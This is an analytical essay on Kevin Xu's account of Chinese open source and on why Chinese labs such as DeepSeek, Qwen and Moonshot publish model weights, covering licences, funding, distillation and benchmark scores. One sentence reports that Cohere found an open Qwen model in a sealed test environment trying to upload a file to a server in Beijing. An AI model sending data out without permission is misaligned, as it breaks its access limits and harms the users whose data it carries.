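# Interconnected on Chinese open-source AI models and open source as national strategy

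## Interconnected and its history of open source in China

Interconnected is a newsletter about technology, business and geopolitics, much of it concerning the United States and China. Kevin Xu, a former technology executive who now runs an investment fund, has written it since February 2020. One of its oldest subjects is open source, which is software published under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Few people outside the software industry cared about Chinese open source until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that anyone could download. Officials and investors in many countries then started asking why Chinese companies were giving away what the leading American ones mostly sell. Xu traces the reasons back about two decades.

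Xu, like much of the industry, also uses "open source" for AI models, where the term is looser. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, and whoever has the weights can run the model. When the Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that customers could use it only through Moonshot's own service, at $2 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent in, and that the company had promised the full weights by 4 November 2026. The model was closed until Moonshot published the weights. It then became an open-weight model, which others can run on their own machines and adapt, within the terms of the licence. It is still not open source in the way that the Linux operating system is. Anyone can build Linux from its published code, but developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data to themselves,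 so outsiders cannot rebuild the models.

Moonshot is one of five Chinese developers that Xu mentions repeatedly. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Z.ai makes the GLM models, and MiniMax sells models under its own name. Xu calls these four "independent labs" because they are not part of a large technology company. The fifth, Qwen, is an in-house lab at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group.

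### Xu's vantage point

Xu moved from China to Canada as a child and went to high school in California. In Interconnected's *Re-Introduction*, he describes working on Barack Obama's first presidential campaign, then in press jobs at the Commerce Department and the White House, before studying law at Stanford, where he also took graduate courses in computer science. He then joined PingCAP, the Chinese start-up behind the open-source database TiDB. The New Stack's *How PingCAP's TiKV Is Set to Process Transactions from China's 800 Million* (2019) gives his title there as general manager of global strategy and operations. He next worked in early-stage investing, and in 2021 he went to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where most open-source developers keep and discuss their code, to lead its international expansion.

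Xu has marketed a Chinese open-source product to foreigners and has worked inside the platform that Chinese developers use, so he can tell an active project from an abandoned one. In 2020, he wrote in Interconnected about open source in China and complained that some large Chinese firms had a reputation for dumping failed internal projects on the public and calling them contributions, and that many projects had documentation only in Chinese.

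Xu also has interests in the industry he covers. In Interconnected Capital's *H1 2026 Performance Update* (2026), he tells investors that his fund avoids companies that make models, which he considers the most confusing layer of the industry. On 30 June 2026 the fund did hold shares in Intel and in Nebius, which rents out AI computing power. Interconnected Capital's *2025 Annual Letter* also shows a holding in WeRide, a Chinese driverless-car company, at the end of 2025. A firm like Nebius stands to gain if businesses run downloadable models on rented machines instead of buying access from OpenAI or Anthropic. Xu expects closed and open models to coexist roughly as the iPhone and Android do, and promises to "vocally advocate" for that outcome. He openly discloses his past jobs, but he helped build part of what he writes about and wants it to survive.

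### The thesis

Xu published *Chinese Open Source: A Definitive History* in Interconnected on 6 March 2026, for readers wondering whether Chinese open source will last or whether Western governments will shut it out. He argues that it grew as an "organic subculture" among engineers and was never a state project like solar panels or batteries. Engineers first used foreign code because their employers needed it, then formed communities, then published serious software of their own. The government embraced open source only in 2021. In Xu's account, the AI labs inherited the engineers' knowledge of how to choose a licence, launch a project, communicate with its users and still make money. He calls the labs' practices "outcomes of a natural and somewhat predictable evolution" and rejects the idea that the model releases are another Chinese scheme to flood the world with surplus goods. He partly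 exempts DeepSeek as a possible anomaly, with a hedge fund behind it and no business model. The history has six acts, and the argument about origins rests on the first four.

### Alibaba drops IBM, Oracle and EMC

In 2008 Alibaba ran on IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage, a combination engineers called IOE. Costs were rising, and the system could not keep up with new shoppers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Jack Ma, the founder, hired Wang Jian, a psychologist by training, from Microsoft Research Asia and gave him a billion yuan a year to get rid of all three suppliers. Many of Wang's engineers had built their careers on IBM and Oracle certifications and disliked the plan, but they moved to cheap standard servers and MySQL, an open-source database. They switched off the last IBM minicomputer in May 2013 and removed Oracle from Taobao's main advertising system in July.

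Xu calls this "de-IOE" campaign the founding myth of Chinese open source. He uses it as an example of a large Chinese company building its infrastructure on open code because of cost and scale rather than nationalism. MySQL, after all, came from Sweden and belonged to Oracle by 2010.

ChinaFile's 2014 report *China Pulling the Plug on Foreign Mainframes* supports Xu's dates, with the same start in 2008 and the same two milestones in 2013, though Alibaba still had Oracle databases that it planned to move by 2015. Taobao, at least, was returning to open source in 2008, whereas Xu describes Alibaba as embracing it that year. According to InfoQ's *China Tech Force* (2015), Taobao started out on open-source software, including MySQL, switched to Oracle as it grew, and then went back to a modified MySQL.

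ChinaFile's account also suggests that the spread of de-IOE beyond Alibaba was not purely commercial. China's planning agency and finance ministry had encouraged government bodies and financial institutions to use domestic systems since 2007, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance strengthened the campaign in 2013. A sales manager at HP said that big state-owned firms and government agencies all leaned towards domestic brands, and that only private and foreign firms ignored de-IOE. Xu writes that the wider tech industry followed Alibaba's example aggressively, which may be true of internet companies, but many of the other early followers were buyers whom the state encouraged to use domestic systems.

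Alibaba was mostly taking code in these years, which does not explain why DeepSeek and Qwen give it away. In his 2020 survey for Interconnected, Xu traced the habit of giving to a 2010 dispute between Tencent and the security company Qihoo 360. Tencent won the antitrust case, but its reputation suffered, and it began publishing some of its code to repair the damage. Heavy use of open source did not lead the retailer JD.com to do the same. Xu praises it in both pieces for adopting Kubernetes, Google's software for managing cloud systems, less than a year after its release, but according to the 2020 survey, its GitHub page had no projects that year.

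### Volunteers and a protest on GitHub

In Xu's account, communities moved China from using open source to contributing to it. By 2018 China had the second-largest body of users on GitHub. The site stayed reachable there despite a temporary block in 2013 and a huge cyberattack in 2015, which Xu attributes to the outcry from programmers who could not work without it. In October 2014 a group of enthusiasts founded Kaiyuanshe, whose name means Open Source Society. Its volunteers run an annual conference and have taught Chinese developers how to collaborate, including how to propose changes to someone else's code and review them constructively. Xu credits these volunteers' years of work for the skill with which the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi teams license their models and manage their communities.

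In March 2019 a programmer opened a GitHub page called 996.ICU to protest against working from 9am to 9pm, six days a week. The name implied that this schedule could put workers in intensive care. Within weeks the page collected more than 200,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes. A law student at the University of Illinois adapted the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, into an Anti-996 License that required any company using the licensed software to obey local labour law and international labour conventions. In August 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry declared the 996 schedule illegal.

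Xu takes the episode as proof that Chinese developers had become numerous and confident enough to organise in public, and the stars alone support that. He also counts the court's decision as the campaign's victory, but his only evidence is that the decision came after the campaign, and he concedes that 996 never really ended.

Kaiyuanshe was less purely grassroots than Xu suggests when he describes it as made up entirely of individuals. A 2014 notice of its founding, carried by Ubuntu Kylin, a Chinese version of Linux, describes an alliance of companies, communities and individuals that also meant to work with universities and government bodies. By 2023 it was being described differently, and *Open Source Software Country Intelligence Report* (Thévenet, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2023), a study for a European Union programme, calls it a consortium of individual volunteers. Xu probably assumed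 that Kaiyuanshe had this later form from the start.

Xu credits Kaiyuanshe with helping to draft the Mulan licence in 2019. It was the first licence in both Chinese and English to win approval from the Open Source Initiative, the body that decides which licences count as open source. Thévenet and colleagues name two other participants, Peking University and the China Open Source Cloud League, which a department of the industry ministry had set up in 2012.

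### Start-ups with venture money

In the mid-2010s, Chinese engineers began to publish open-source projects for users worldwide. Apache Kylin, a tool for analysing very large data sets, came out of eBay's research centre in China, and its makers later founded the company Kyligence. TiDB, a database, appeared in 2015. Its three founders had worked on databases and infrastructure at Chinese internet companies, including JD.com, and were inspired by Google's paper on its Spanner database. Their company, PingCAP, attracted hundreds of millions in venture funding. Xu recalls that a few thousand stars on GitHub could easily bring in a few million dollars of seed money.

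The big companies felt the pressure. Baidu open-sourced its self-driving software, Apollo, in 2017. Alibaba's fintech affiliate Ant had a database, OceanBase, that dated from the de-IOE years. Ant Financial's *TPC Benchmark C Executive Summary* (2020) records 707 million transactions a minute on a standard industry test, using a system of more than 1,500 database nodes that cost 2.8 billion yuan. But according to Xu, OceanBase won little following while it stayed closed and TiDB "bloomed in the open". Ant spun OceanBase out in 2020, and the new company published the code in 2021.

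PingCAP is the closest precedent in this history for the AI labs. It had to give its product away, win users abroad and find something to charge for, and Moonshot and Z.ai face much the same task. Xu's own involvement also matters most here, since he worked for PingCAP and advised Kyligence. His choice of these two companies is defensible, because in 2020 he could find no other Chinese open-source start-ups that had reached a decent size. But if only two had grown by then, the playbook was much less proven than that word suggests, and easy venture money may explain part of its success.

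### Huawei after the blacklist

Huawei, the telecoms and phone maker, ranked among the top contributors to the core of Linux by 2018 but was content to build on other people's projects. The US Commerce Department blacklisted it on 15 May 2019, cutting it off from American chips and the Google-led Android ecosystem, even though Android's code is open. Huawei had been working on substitutes since 2012 and now published them in quick succession. The server operating system openEuler came out on the last day of 2019, followed by a database and the AI framework MindSpore during 2020. In September 2020 Huawei released OpenHarmony, a mobile operating system, which it contributed to help start the new OpenAtom Foundation.

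Xu concludes from this that open source had become a matter of survival, and that Chinese companies had learned that good code does not succeed unless outside developers build on it. *Open code, closed system*, a June 2025 commentary from the Polish research institute OSW, agrees that American sanctions pushed Huawei toward open source.

Huawei is a poor precedent for the labs, though. It was replacing technology it had lost, and it had difficulty attracting foreign developers. In late 2021, Xu himself noted in Interconnected that OpenHarmony was hosted on Gitee, a Chinese alternative to GitHub with limited appeal outside the country. DeepSeek and Moonshot, by contrast, put their models where foreigners would find them. Xu also notes that OpenAtom had government backing, so the state was already involved before the point where his account introduces it.

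### What an insider's history can establish

Xu describes a subculture that officials barely noticed, but Thévenet and colleagues describe more than 25 years of public and private effort, with a blurred line between the two. They list three examples that Xu's history leaves out: Red Flag Linux, a Chinese operating system begun in 1999; a union to promote open source, which companies and universities formed in 2004 under the guidance of government departments; and a university alliance whose open-source training the education ministry approved in 2012.

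Xu's claim that the government played a "minimal role" for most of this period is too strong. A minor role, mostly in training and promotion, fits the record better. Xu could reply that the government's efforts produced little that developers wanted, and the company behind Red Flag did close in 2014. But OSW credits the first Chinese Linux with attracting the generation of enthusiasts who later shaped the field.

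The central finding holds despite these corrections. Well before DeepSeek, engineers in China knew how to run an open project for a worldwide audience, and they hadn't needed a ministry to order them to learn. By 2021, the American payments company Square was using one of their projects, TiDB.

It is less clear whether they caused the AI releases. Near the end, Xu asks whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, ever crashed a party for Programmers' Day, a holiday Chinese developers made up for 24 October because 1,024 is a power of two. He also asks whether Moonshot's Yang Zhilin ever attended a Kaiyuanshe webinar. The questions are playful and he leaves them unanswered, but in his earlier account of Kaiyuanshe he treats the answer as yes. He names a path to TiDB, from JD.com's engineering teams to PingCAP's founders, but for the labs he names nobody who made a comparable move.

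Xu's own forecasts are a fair test of how "predictable" the evolution was. In that late-2021 post for Interconnected, he picked the six Chinese projects with the best chance of global influence by 2025: Apollo, OpenHarmony, Alibaba's chip design OpenXuantie, TiDB, OceanBase and OpenResty, a tool for routing web traffic. None was a language model. The miss is forgivable, since DeepSeek did not yet exist and the ministry plan that prompted the post was about industrial infrastructure, but few people were better placed than Xu to see where the culture was heading.

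Some Chinese labs may simply have been copying DeepSeek's recent success. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, as observing that some Chinese labs with top-tier models "literally started their foundation model effort after DeepSeek". Still, copying that success within months takes engineers who are already skilled. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is harder for Xu to explain, because it came out of the same developer culture, yet Interconnected Capital's July letter singles it out as the one Chinese company that consistently releases closed models.

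The missing evidence would show who at each lab chose the licence and ran the launch, where those people had worked before, and what they said about it at the time. OSI's *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era* documents one tie between the old community and the new labs. In it, a member of Ant Group, which now trains its own models, describes a report on open language models that her team and Kaiyuanshe produced together and released in September 2025, eight months after R1.

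## What company behaviour shows about why Chinese labs release their weights

Chinese labs have the skilled engineers to run a good open release, but that doesn't explain why a company would spend heavily on a model and then let its rivals download it. Xu offers several commercial reasons, and since he wrote, DeepSeek and Alibaba have both changed course in ways that test his reasons.

### Reasons to give a model away

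In *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, a June 2025 Interconnected post, Xu writes that most Chinese labs admitted they were behind when ChatGPT appeared. Such a lab would struggle to sell a second-best model. If it gives the model away, outside developers adapt and improve it, which helps the lab catch up. The leader also finds it harder to charge for its model when customers can get one nearly as good for free. Xu thinks Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama models for the same reason. The comparison is useful because Meta had no Chinese state behind it. It also implies that a lab may stop publishing its weights once it catches up.

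Openness also helps with hiring. AI research is still close to academia, where people make their names by publishing, and an open lab lets researchers keep publishing while earning an industry salary. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview from January 2025, Xu said that many engineers will accept less money to work at a more open company. He also noticed that Liang, who rarely gives interviews, uses each one to recruit. Xu thinks people move between universities and companies more in China than in America. Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, requires researchers who want promotion to spend time at companies it has invested in.

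The Chinese market for business software is weak, and Xu regards open source as one of the few ways for Chinese AI companies to win users abroad, where many buyers distrust Chinese suppliers. A buyer who downloads the weights can run the model without sending any data to its developer. Some distrust remains, however. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI company Cohere ran an open Qwen model in a sealed-off test environment and said the model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing.

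Xu describes one motive, the desire for recognition, that has little to do with money. Chinese engineers know that people in the West often dismiss their work as stolen, and they are thrilled when a Silicon Valley company uses their code. Some fix bugs for these users in the middle of the night without pay. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* quotes Liang making a similar point, that open source is "like a cultural practice, rather than a business practice".

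A lab that releases its weights can still earn money for chips by hosting the model. Most customers lack the hardware or staff to run a very large model, so they pay the lab to run it and send requests through an API, a connection between their software and the lab's servers. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that companies that install DeepSeek's models on their own machines owe it nothing under the MIT licence, so its business income must come from the API. In February 2025 DeepSeek put its theoretical daily revenue at $562,027, with a profit equal to 545% of its costs. ChinaTalk treats the sum as real earnings, but DeepSeek had calculated it by pricing every token at R1's full rate, including those it served free in its app.

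Anyone can host the same weights and undercut the lab, which Liang seems to accept. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, translated from a leaked recording that Liang has not confirmed, has him telling investors that model companies will never take most of the profit, because there are too many of them and only time and cost separate them. If he is right, secrecy protects little, and the lab that runs its models most cheaply will earn the most.

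Alibaba has more to sell. It gives Qwen away and then sells API access, cloud services and computing power to Qwen's users, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?*. *Why open source looks different in China*, a talk at the 2026 FOSDEM conference, says Alibaba wants a monopoly and expects the money to come later.

### Three structural advantages

In the same June 2025 post, Xu listed three "structural advantages" that China has in open-source AI. He drew partly on a podcast interview with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks.

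The first advantage is expertise. Xu cites research by the MacroPolo project, which found that 47% of top AI talent earned their undergraduate degrees in China. He adds that Chinese factories and biotech companies produce specialists whom the labs need for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs and so requires people who know the trade to judge them. The second is data. The third is that Chinese labs publish by default, a habit they took from academic research. Stoica argues that this saves effort, because open labs can build on one another's weights and tools while the leading American labs do more or less the same work in secret.

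Only the third advantage, that publishing is the default, bears directly on why labs release their weights. Experts and data would help a closed lab just as much, and ByteDance, the closed exception, had the same pool of talent to draw on and plenty of its own data. But saying that labs publish because publishing is their default nearly restates the question. Xu seems aware of this, since he writes that the default was not inevitable and explains it by the need to catch up.

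### The data claim, a year later

In 2025 Xu argued that Chinese labs had a data advantage for two reasons. Chinese industry generates large amounts of data about real problems, which he considered the best kind for training and testing models. Chinese labs could also use the rest of the world's internet while having the Chinese internet almost to themselves, because OpenAI and most other closed American labs had chosen to stay out of China. Even then he had doubts about the second reason, since censors keep deleting Chinese web pages and companies such as Tencent and ByteDance wall off what their users write. He still called the combination "quite the data advantage".

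By June 2026, Xu had visited most of the leading Chinese labs and changed his view. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, he writes that China has no data advantage in developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones (Xu, 2026). He still makes an exception for manufacturing and supply chains. He no longer counts access to two internets as a benefit, and he repeats that the Chinese internet shrinks from time to time.

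American labs pay companies such as Scale and Surge, which hire software engineers and consultants to label and evaluate data. Xu's new point is that China has no comparable industry. One team told his group that it had tried Chinese vendors, but the quality was so poor that they wasted its time. A researcher there said he loved Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that labs everywhere use. Xu presents this as disproving a popular myth, but doesn't mention that he had published a more careful version of the myth himself.

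The revision is probably right. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that good annotation costs as much in China as in America and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He says Chinese labs had worked on the problem for only about half a year, and expects them to have it fairly well under control within another year. Xu also thinks the market will fill the gap. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, supports the exception for industry, counting industrial data among China's strengths.

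Lab visits are good evidence for this kind of finding, because a researcher has little reason to invent a complaint about bad vendors. They are weaker evidence of why the founder chose to publish the weights, because the researcher may not know and the founder has reasons to give visitors an attractive answer.

### Distillation as a shortcut

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of adversarial distillation, which means training their models on Claude's outputs against Anthropic's wishes. In Interconnected, Xu writes that the labs were short of data and wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning to train particular skills such as coding. All three are independent labs, whereas Qwen, ByteDance's Seed and Xiaomi's MiMo can use data from other parts of their parent companies and so have less need to distil. Xu therefore expects a ban on distillation to set back some independent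 labs for a while but make little difference to the in-house ones.

The explanation fits the three labs on Anthropic's list, but Anthropic chose which labs to include. The list omits Z.ai and StepFun, which are also independent, and Xu acknowledges that in-house labs may distil without being caught. The White House has since made its own accusation over Moonshot's Kimi K3, and China has replied. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the issue as a way for Washington to align Congress and the executive branch on AI policy.

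Distillation may explain how a lab with little data built a strong model, but not why the lab released the weights, since a closed lab could distil just as easily. At most, a lab that saved money by distilling has less to recover from customers.

Xu also suggests that letting some distillation continue might help keep China behind, because the student model "can never be more capable than the teacher model". That isn't true in general. In 2018 Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate teachers of identical design, and the students outperformed their teachers. Labs can also train a student further on problems with checkable answers, so that it learns from its own successes. AlphaGo, which Liang himself used as an example for his investors, first learned from human games and later played a move that astonished human experts.

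A more recent case is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Stan reports that in charts Alibaba published, it scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 59.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. The result gives little reason to assume that an accused lab must stay behind, though it doesn't prove that a student beat its teacher, because outsiders cannot tell which Claude outputs, if any, went into K3.1. Xu himself takes back most of the claim in his next sentence, saying that the people who build the student can carry it past the teacher.

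### DeepSeek finds investors

DeepSeek was Xu's main example of a lab that published because nobody was asking it for a return. Chinese venture capitalists turned Liang down in 2023, so his hedge fund paid for the research. In the January 2025 interview, Xu said that DeepSeek was willing to publish as much as it liked because it had no commercial goals, and he guessed that it would keep this structure for "another year or two". A year later, in Interconnected, he called the lack of a business model DeepSeek's only enduring advantage. He wrote that if the lab ever took on an outside investor, "what made DeepSeek DeepSeek would be ruined for good".

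The structure lasted another 17 months, until DeepSeek closed a first outside round of about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026. Liang supplied some 20 billion of it himself, which *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes as a way for him to keep control. A Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026) lists 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL and 1 billion from a national AI investment fund. Xu had expected DeepSeek to need outside money if Washington loosened its chip controls and Nvidia's products came back on sale. *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa) attributes the round to a powerful new American model.

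DeepSeek's second funding round was interrupted in July, when Liang's remarks to investors leaked and went viral. Within days, DeepSeek told prospective backers that it was suspending the deal, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. By 20 November, the investors had taken a 17.3% stake at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, which drew on company registration records. The investors include the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom.

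So the phrase "no business model" is out of date. In the transcript, Liang contrasts DeepSeek with Bell Labs, the American telephone monopoly's research laboratory, which he says did not need to commercialise, "whereas we explicitly do". He hoped to earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 and thought that, at worst, API sales alone could support a listed company. Yet The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he told investors DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, and that openness and earning money were compatible.

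So far, this counts against Xu's explanation. If freedom from investors caused DeepSeek's openness, DeepSeek should have become less open when investors arrived. As of August, it had still released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTalk. But only a few months have passed since they invested, and shareholders who paid this much may yet ask DeepSeek to keep some model weights private.

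It is harder to say whether the money has "ruined" DeepSeek in Xu's sense, which concerned whether its researchers are free of internal politics. Liang says that his staff rarely work overtime and choose about half of their projects themselves, but he said this while asking investors for money. The same caution applies to his statement to those investors that the government would not give him "a single cent". The national fund then put in its billion, though as an investment rather than a gift.

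### The premature death of Qwen

Alibaba, by contrast, is a large listed company with shareholders to satisfy. In early March 2026 Junyang Lin, who led the Qwen team, resigned publicly during a reorganisation. Xu first expected Alibaba to keep up its open releases for at least another quarter or two. By 19 March he had changed his mind, writing that "Qwen, as we know it, is dead" in the free opening of a subscriber-only post, *"Death" of Qwen and the "Hundred Claws War"* (Xu, 2026).

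Xu cited two signs that Alibaba was moving away from open source. In the company's latest results, open source came up only once, when the finance chief praised Qwen's billion downloads, and to Xu this sounded like an obituary. Alibaba had also put the Qwen researchers, the consumer app and its chip designers into a new division called Token Hub, led by chief executive Eddie Wu, with a five-year revenue target of $100 billion. Xu attributed the change to Alibaba's business strategy. He dismissed rumours that officials had ordered the company to stop giving models away, since the premier had just promised to support open source.

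Events then went against him. On 3 August Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (weights), and promised to publish them a week later. It had never opened a model of that size, according to Quartz (2026). Alibaba published the weights as promised, a few weeks after Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls the largest and best open-weight model up to then. On 16 November Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. It promised to release smaller versions soon, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

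The obituary was wrong about the rest of 2026, because Alibaba published its biggest open model less than five months later. But Xu was right that Alibaba had no lasting commitment to opening its best work. His first forecast, of a slower shift to closed models, was probably more accurate.

He was also late. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, about a closed model that came out between the reorganisation and the August release, notes that Alibaba had kept the weights of its top-tier models closed since late 2025. That was months before Lin resigned, so the reorganisation may have hardened the policy but cannot have started it.

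Rivalry explains the August exception better than a change of policy does. Moonshot had just taken the lead among open models, and Alibaba responded with an open release of its own, much as Xu's account of catching up would predict. By November Alibaba was advertising coding scores above those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it had less reason to release its weights, although its own charts still showed Kimi well ahead on Terminal-Bench. Safety may also have been a factor, since Stan notes that Alibaba had removed training data meant to improve hacking skills after earlier Qwen models came under scrutiny. Either a revenue target or a fear of misuse would lead Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed, so the release alone is not enough to identify the motive.

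### Chip scarcity

A rival explanation is that American controls on exports of advanced AI chips lead Chinese labs to release their weights. A lab with few chips cannot serve customers all over the world. If it publishes the weights, foreign companies can run the model on their own hardware, including chips that the lab is not allowed to buy. The lab gives up hosting income, but it lacked the capacity to earn much of that income anyway.

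Chinese labs are short of computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Liang has called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint. ChinaTalk, citing the leaked minutes, reports that Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies.

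But chip controls cannot have forced the labs to open their models, because ByteDance faces the same controls and stays closed. Alibaba opened one flagship and closed the next within four months, while the controls remained in place. Meta faced no such controls when it opened Llama. The chip shortage more likely strengthens the motives that Xu describes, because a lab with little capacity to host its models gives up less by releasing the weights and gains more from outsiders who improve the models on their own machines.

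The split between independent and in-house labs fits this weaker version. ByteDance and Alibaba probably have more chips than DeepSeek, and they hold back more of their best models. But they also have more data and income from other businesses, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of chips. DeepSeek may provide a cleaner test, because Liang plans to build large computing clusters and now has the money. Scarcity will look like the better explanation if DeepSeek gets the chips and then closes its models, while Xu's emphasis on culture and recruitment will look stronger if it keeps publishing them.

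## What licences, test scores and prices show about Chinese and US models

A lab that publishes a model's weights can still use the licence to decide who may use them commercially. In 2025 Xu thought DeepSeek's licensing was so permissive that OpenAI had to follow. He cited as evidence gpt-oss, a pair of models OpenAI released in August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

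### DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

On the day gpt-oss launched, Xu compared it with DeepSeek's R1 in Interconnected. OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as R1's MIT licence. Both models show their full reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also published its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. DeepSeek had published its own tokenizer and a series of code libraries, and Xu still considered it much more open than OpenAI on tools.

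Xu called this "positive-sum" competition. In most of the rivalry between the US and China, each side tries to deprive the other of something, such as chips or rare earths. Here a release in one country prompted a release in the other, and developers everywhere could use both. Xu made the strong claim that OpenAI would not have released gpt-oss the way it did if DeepSeek had not released R1 as it did.

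The timing supports part of this. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company had been on "the wrong side of history" over open source. R1 probably helped persuade OpenAI to release something.

It is much less clear that R1 shaped the release. Alibaba and the French company Mistral were already using Apache 2.0. Visible reasoning comes with open weights, because anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read every token it produces. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November 2024, showed its reasoning before R1, which Xu believed was the first model to do so. OpenAI's launch post advised developers not to show the reasoning to users because it could contain false or harmful material, whereas Xu thought OpenAI wanted to build trust with users by displaying it.

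Xu complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had both published misleading training figures, 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for gpt-oss and 2.66 million hours on the H800 for R1. The second figure is actually for pre-training V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 2.664 million hours for that stage and 2.788 million for the whole training run. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 more hours. Xu is right that such figures leave out the experiments before a final run, but DeepSeek says so in the V3 report.

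### Who may use the weights

The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires users to mark the files they change, and it grants them patent rights, which they lose if they sue over patents in the software. Under either licence, a company of any size can sell a service built on the model without asking permission.

Xu contrasted these terms with Meta's licence for Llama, which he described as free until the model has 700 million monthly users. In fact, if a company's own products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released that version of Llama, the company must ask Meta for permission to use it, and Meta can refuse. The clause therefore affects almost no one except a handful of Meta's largest rivals.

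The contrast between permissive Chinese licences and a corporate American one was oversimplified even in 2025. In 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model in its Qwen2.5 series, under a licence that required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission. Alibaba switched to Apache 2.0 for the whole Qwen3 family in 2025.

Moonshot then tightened its licence terms. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the clause that Moonshot added to the MIT licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display "Kimi K2" prominently in their product. A year later, Moonshot dropped the MIT name for K3's licence. Any business that hosts models for customers must now sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if it and its affiliates together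 took in more than $20 million over any 12 months.

For hosting companies, this is much stricter than Meta's clause. The $20 million threshold applies to a company's total revenue, not just its revenue from K3, so it covers every large cloud provider and many small ones. A bank or retailer that runs K3 for its own staff is unaffected. The condition protects Moonshot's income from hosting the model itself. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did. They may have agreed terms with Moonshot, but the model's files also take up 1.56 terabytes, which makes it expensive for anyone to run.

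Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists another custom licence. But DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both released in 2026, have the MIT licence, according to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 and China's Open-Weight Model Wave*. Xu's contrast still holds between DeepSeek and Meta, but no longer between Chinese and American labs in general.

Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". Xu was less careful when he called gpt-oss "truly open source software". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

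### Kimi's scores from K2 to K3.1

The Kimi models are a good test of how close Chinese labs have come to US ones, because Moonshot has repeatedly led the open-weight field. In the free opening of *Kimi Kimi on the Wall*, a subscriber-only post, Xu (2025) reported that K2 Thinking had overtaken gpt-oss as the "smartest" open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. He also warned that labs could game such tests and that the choice between models was becoming a matter of taste. That result is now out of date, and Moonshot plans to retire the whole K2 series by the end of December 2026.

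In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57, third among all models. It had changed its tests by October, when K3.1 Pro scored 55. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) shows that K3 scored 44 on the October version. Scores from different versions of the index cannot be compared. The December scores below come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and use the Progress Index, a separate scale that Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time.

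| Date and scale | Kimi model | US closed models | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, Intelligence Index (history) | K3: 57 | Comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2: 51; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 44 |
| 23 October 2026, Intelligence Index v4.3 (history) | K3.1 Pro: 55 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Kimi K3: 44 |
| 27 October 2026, Intelligence Index v5 | K3.1 Pro: 46 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 57 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3: 32 |
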